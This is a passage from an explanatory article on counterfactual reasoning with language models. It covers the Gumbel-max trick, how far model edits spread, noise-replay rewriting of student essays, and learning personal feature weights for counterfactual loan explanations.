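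The survey is better evidence that preferences depend on the topic than that people generally prefer more distant counterfactuals. The comments in favour of more detail sound like the car-loan applicant who wrote "That's it?", and some people clearly do distrust small changes. But those comments came from only about 7% of the comparisons on those two topics, and a worker who wants more detail may not want larger changes to each feature.

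### The Gumbel-max trick

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If we change the prompt and generate the text again, the new text may differ because of the new prompt or because the random draws were different. Reusing the original draws removes the second cause.

The Gumbel-max trick makes the draws reusable. For each token *v* with probability *p<sub>v</sub>*, the program draws a random number *g<sub>v</sub>* from a Gumbel distribution, which it can do by computing −ln(−ln *u*) for a random *u* between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest total:

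$$\arg\max_v\,(\ln p_v+g_v)$$

Each token is still chosen with exactly its original probability, but all the randomness is now in the numbers *g<sub>v</sub>*, called the noise, which the program can save.

Suppose that a model is completing "The nurse gave the patient some …" and has only three tokens to choose from. We then replace "nurse" with "cook" or "pharmacist" and keep the noise:

| Token | Noise | Nurse: probability | Nurse: total | Cook: probability | Cook: total | Pharmacist: probability | Pharmacist: total |
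|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| food | 1.5 | 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.6 | **0.99** | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| medicine | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.71 | 0.1 | −1.40 | 0.7 | **0.54** |

The nurse gives food, although water was more likely, because "food" got a high random draw. The cook also gives food, and the pharmacist gives medicine. If we had replaced "nurse" with a word that did not change the probabilities, reusing the old noise would certainly have produced "food" again, while new noise would have produced it only 30% of the time.

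*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the general rule, known as counterfactual stability. Another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. For the cook, the probability of "food" doubled and the others fell, so "food" had to stay. For the pharmacist, "medicine" became 3.5 times as likely and "food" only a third as likely, so a switch was possible.

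The same rule applies at every later token. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and that it is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and keep the noise, the next sentence is about the colour of lavender, but with new noise it thanks the user for asking. The noise corresponds to a set of background causes in a causal model, and the program holds all of them fixed, as in Pearl's method.

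Most texts come without a record of their noise, but a program can infer noise that would have produced them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this one position at a time. The program draws a total for the token that appeared, draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the model's scores to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeating the process can give different counterfactuals.

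### How far an edit inside a model spreads

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to see how a model's text would have differed if someone had altered the model first. They tested several kinds of alteration on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. One kind edits a single fact, for example to place the Louvre in Rome or the koala's habitat in New Zealand. Another, called steering, shifts the model's internal vectors in a chosen direction, for example to change the gender in biographies. They also compared Llama 3 with a version trained to follow instructions.

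The original models continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences with up to 25 more tokens. The altered models then generated their own continuations using the noise inferred from the originals. The sentences were unlikely to concern the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. The fact edits changed the text least, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. In one example, the koala edit changed an unrelated species' location from south-eastern Mexico to south-eastern Switzerland.

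Changes spread because each new token becomes part of the context for the next. The method may add to the spread, since the program stores noise by position. If the altered model uses two tokens where the original used one, every later word gets the noise its neighbour had in the original, and the text may drift for that reason alone. The 10–15% is an edit distance, so it is only a rough guide to how much the meaning changed.

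Ravfogel and colleagues also tested 75 sentences that did mention both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, only 54.6% of the new versions put the museum in Rome. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and in the new version it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The researchers count such changes as a failure to be minimal, which is fair if the goal was to alter one fact. But a pope would be a more plausible founder if the Louvre had been in Rome, so some of these changes may be reasonable consequences of the move.

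### Rewriting students' work

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use replayed noise to show students an improved version of their own writing. Their program infers noise from a student's text, asks the model for a version that would earn a different mark, and replays the noise at a reduced strength β:

$$\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+\beta g_v)$$

Here ℓ<sub>*v*</sub> is the model's raw score for a token and serves the same purpose as ln *p<sub>v</sub>*. A higher β keeps the rewrite closer to the student's text. The researchers used 0.1 for summaries of short passages and 0.05 for essays, so the noise mostly affected choices between tokens with similar scores.

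They also trained the model on students' writing and on pairs of texts with different marks. The table shows the separate effects of the training and the noise for Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity is one minus the normalised character edit distance. Validity is the agreement between the requested mark and the mark a separate scoring model gave, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Method | Similarity, summaries | Validity, summaries | Similarity, essays | Validity, essays |
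|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits, no training | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Training without replayed noise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Training with replayed noise | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The gain in validity came from the training. Replaying the noise made the rewrites more similar to the originals, with almost no downside for summaries but a considerable one for essays.

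Four English teachers then each compared rewrites of 50 summaries from the full method and the minimal-edit prompt. The researchers had set both methods to aim for top marks, and the scoring model rated the two sets about equally. In 200 comparisons, the teachers judged the full method's rewrite more similar to the student's summary 64 times and the prompt's 39 times, with 97 ties. The full method therefore won 62% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a modest advantage but one unlikely to be due to chance. On a scale where 1 meant no similarity, 2 slight and 3 clear, the full method averaged 1.77 and the prompt 1.67, so neither reliably produced rewrites that teachers considered close to the student's work.

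The teachers found the two sets equally useful overall. But when they judged the full method's rewrite to be the more similar one, they called it more useful in 47 cases and less useful in 16. This suggests closeness matters for teaching, although a teacher who liked a rewrite may have rated it higher on both questions.

McNichols and colleagues also tested edit distance directly, and found a moderate correlation (0.48) between their similarity score and the teachers' average ratings. The teachers did not agree closely with each other either (0.29, where 1 is perfect), partly because one of them answered "same" for 36 of the 50 summaries.

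Inferred noise is less informative when a person wrote the text. The student did not choose each word by adding random numbers to a language model's scores, and may have planned the paragraph in advance or revised it afterward. In a test with the untrained model, replaying the noise at full strength gave a similarity of 0.61 when the prompt included the student's text, but only 0.33 when it didn't. The noise therefore seems to help mainly when the model can see the student's text.

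### When the same noise gives the wrong answer

A model's token probabilities do not determine what it would have written. Instead of using the Gumbel-max trick, one can lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and choose the token at a random point. This gives the same probabilities but can give different counterfactuals.

The counterfactual outcome depends on the order of the options on the line, which is arbitrary. In the example, the nurse gave food. If the order is water, food, medicine, the point must lie between 0.5 and 0.8, and with the pharmacist's probabilities every such point falls on "medicine". If the order is food, water, medicine, the point lies between 0 and 0.3, and the pharmacist gives food or water but never medicine.

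The Gumbel-max trick does not depend on token order. Ravfogel and colleagues also show that, if the sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But they acknowledge that other sampling methods are also counterfactually stable and may give different counterfactuals. The trick is a sensible convention, and the text it produces is what the model would have written under that convention.

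A more practical problem is that the noise is attached to tokens, whose meaning can change from one scene to another. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the lion. The saved noise makes the token "2" more likely, so a cautious player becomes more likely to do something reckless.

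Pona and colleagues propose keeping the meaning of the choice fixed instead. A person or another language model first sorts the options into categories, here cautious and courageous. The program infers noise that explains the cautious choice, uses it to predict the category in the new scene, and picks an option in that category. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than replaying token noise did. But the result depends on which categories somebody decides to use. If they were "moves" and "stays still", the same player might have responded differently to the lion.

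### Learning the weights from choices

One worker in the lung cancer survey wrote that they would take yellow fingers over anxiety "any day". Population data can show how often anxiety and yellow fingers occur together, but not which of the two a particular person would rather have. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a way to learn such preferences from each person's choices.

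The researchers recruited 43 people for two interviews of about an hour, and 41 completed both. Participants imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between two plans for getting approved. The plans could change their income, credit score, education, type of employment and the amount they asked for. The researchers measured each plan by a weighted distance:

$$d_w(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

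Plain proximity gives every feature the same weight. In the pilot, where most choices had favoured plain proximity over a weighted distance, the researchers had set the weights themselves. In the main study, they estimated separate weights for each person from 25 choices in the first interview, using the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each feature a strength *b*, and the probability that a person would rather change feature *i* than feature *j* is

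$$\frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}$$

For example, if someone's strength is 1 for the loan amount and 0 for the credit score, they would rather change the loan amount about 73% of the time. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is −*b<sub>i</sub>*, so a feature that someone is happy to change adds less to the distance.

This step has a technical weakness. The weighted distance depends on where zero lies on the scale of strengths, but people's choices don't determine that, because adding the same number to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one plan changes the loan amount by 0.3 of its range and another changes the credit score by 0.2 of its range. If the loan amount has a weight of 1 and the credit score a weight of 2, the distances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the first plan is closer. Weights of 11 and 12 fit the same choices equally well, but they give distances of 3.3 and 2.4, so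 the second plan is closer.

The learned weights still predicted people's choices well. In the second interview, each participant saw 15 new pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan was closer by plain proximity and the other by that person's weights. On average, participants chose the plan that fitted their weights 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 did so at least 70% of the time, and only two chose the plain-proximity plan more than half the time.

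This is strong evidence that personal weights improve on equal ones, but 80% is not the measure's accuracy for ordinary choices. The two distances disagreed on every pair, so a score of 80% for personal weights meant about 20% for plain proximity. In everyday use, the same plan would often be closer by both distances. The pilot's result for plain proximity is not a fairer comparison, because the competing plans there came from weights that suited few participants.

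Participants also had limits. One would not accept any plan that required a credit score above 780, and another could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job. The researchers therefore propose a two-stage model in which people first reject plans that exceed any of their limits, then choose the closest remaining plan by their own weights. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 67% and 95%. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same interviews to design the model, so it needs a test on new people.

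### Whether one person's weights suit another

Weights don't seem to carry over well from one person to another. Two participants in the pilot ranked the five features by how they felt about changing them, and they put the loan amount at opposite ends. In the first interviews of the main study, the researchers used shared weights based on the pilot, and most participants chose the plan that fitted those weights only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The researchers did not test one participant's weights on another's choices, which would have been more direct. People in similar circumstances might well share weights to some extent, and a program could start from a group's average and adjust it as each person makes choices.

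It is even less clear that the weights would carry over to another domain. All the choices in this study concerned an imaginary loan, with five features and invented data. A weight for education would not help in a domain such as lung cancer, and even the same feature could have a different weight elsewhere, since someone willing to borrow less might refuse a lower salary.

The weights also measure how willing people are to make a change, which can differ from how large they think it is. A participant may consider a new degree a small change but still not want to spend three years earning it. For text, researchers could ask people which of two edits is smaller and fit the same kind of model to their answers, but they would first have to choose the features. If all number changes shared a single weight, changing the dose in R would count the same as changing the patient's room number, although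 almost no pharmacist would consider those changes equal.
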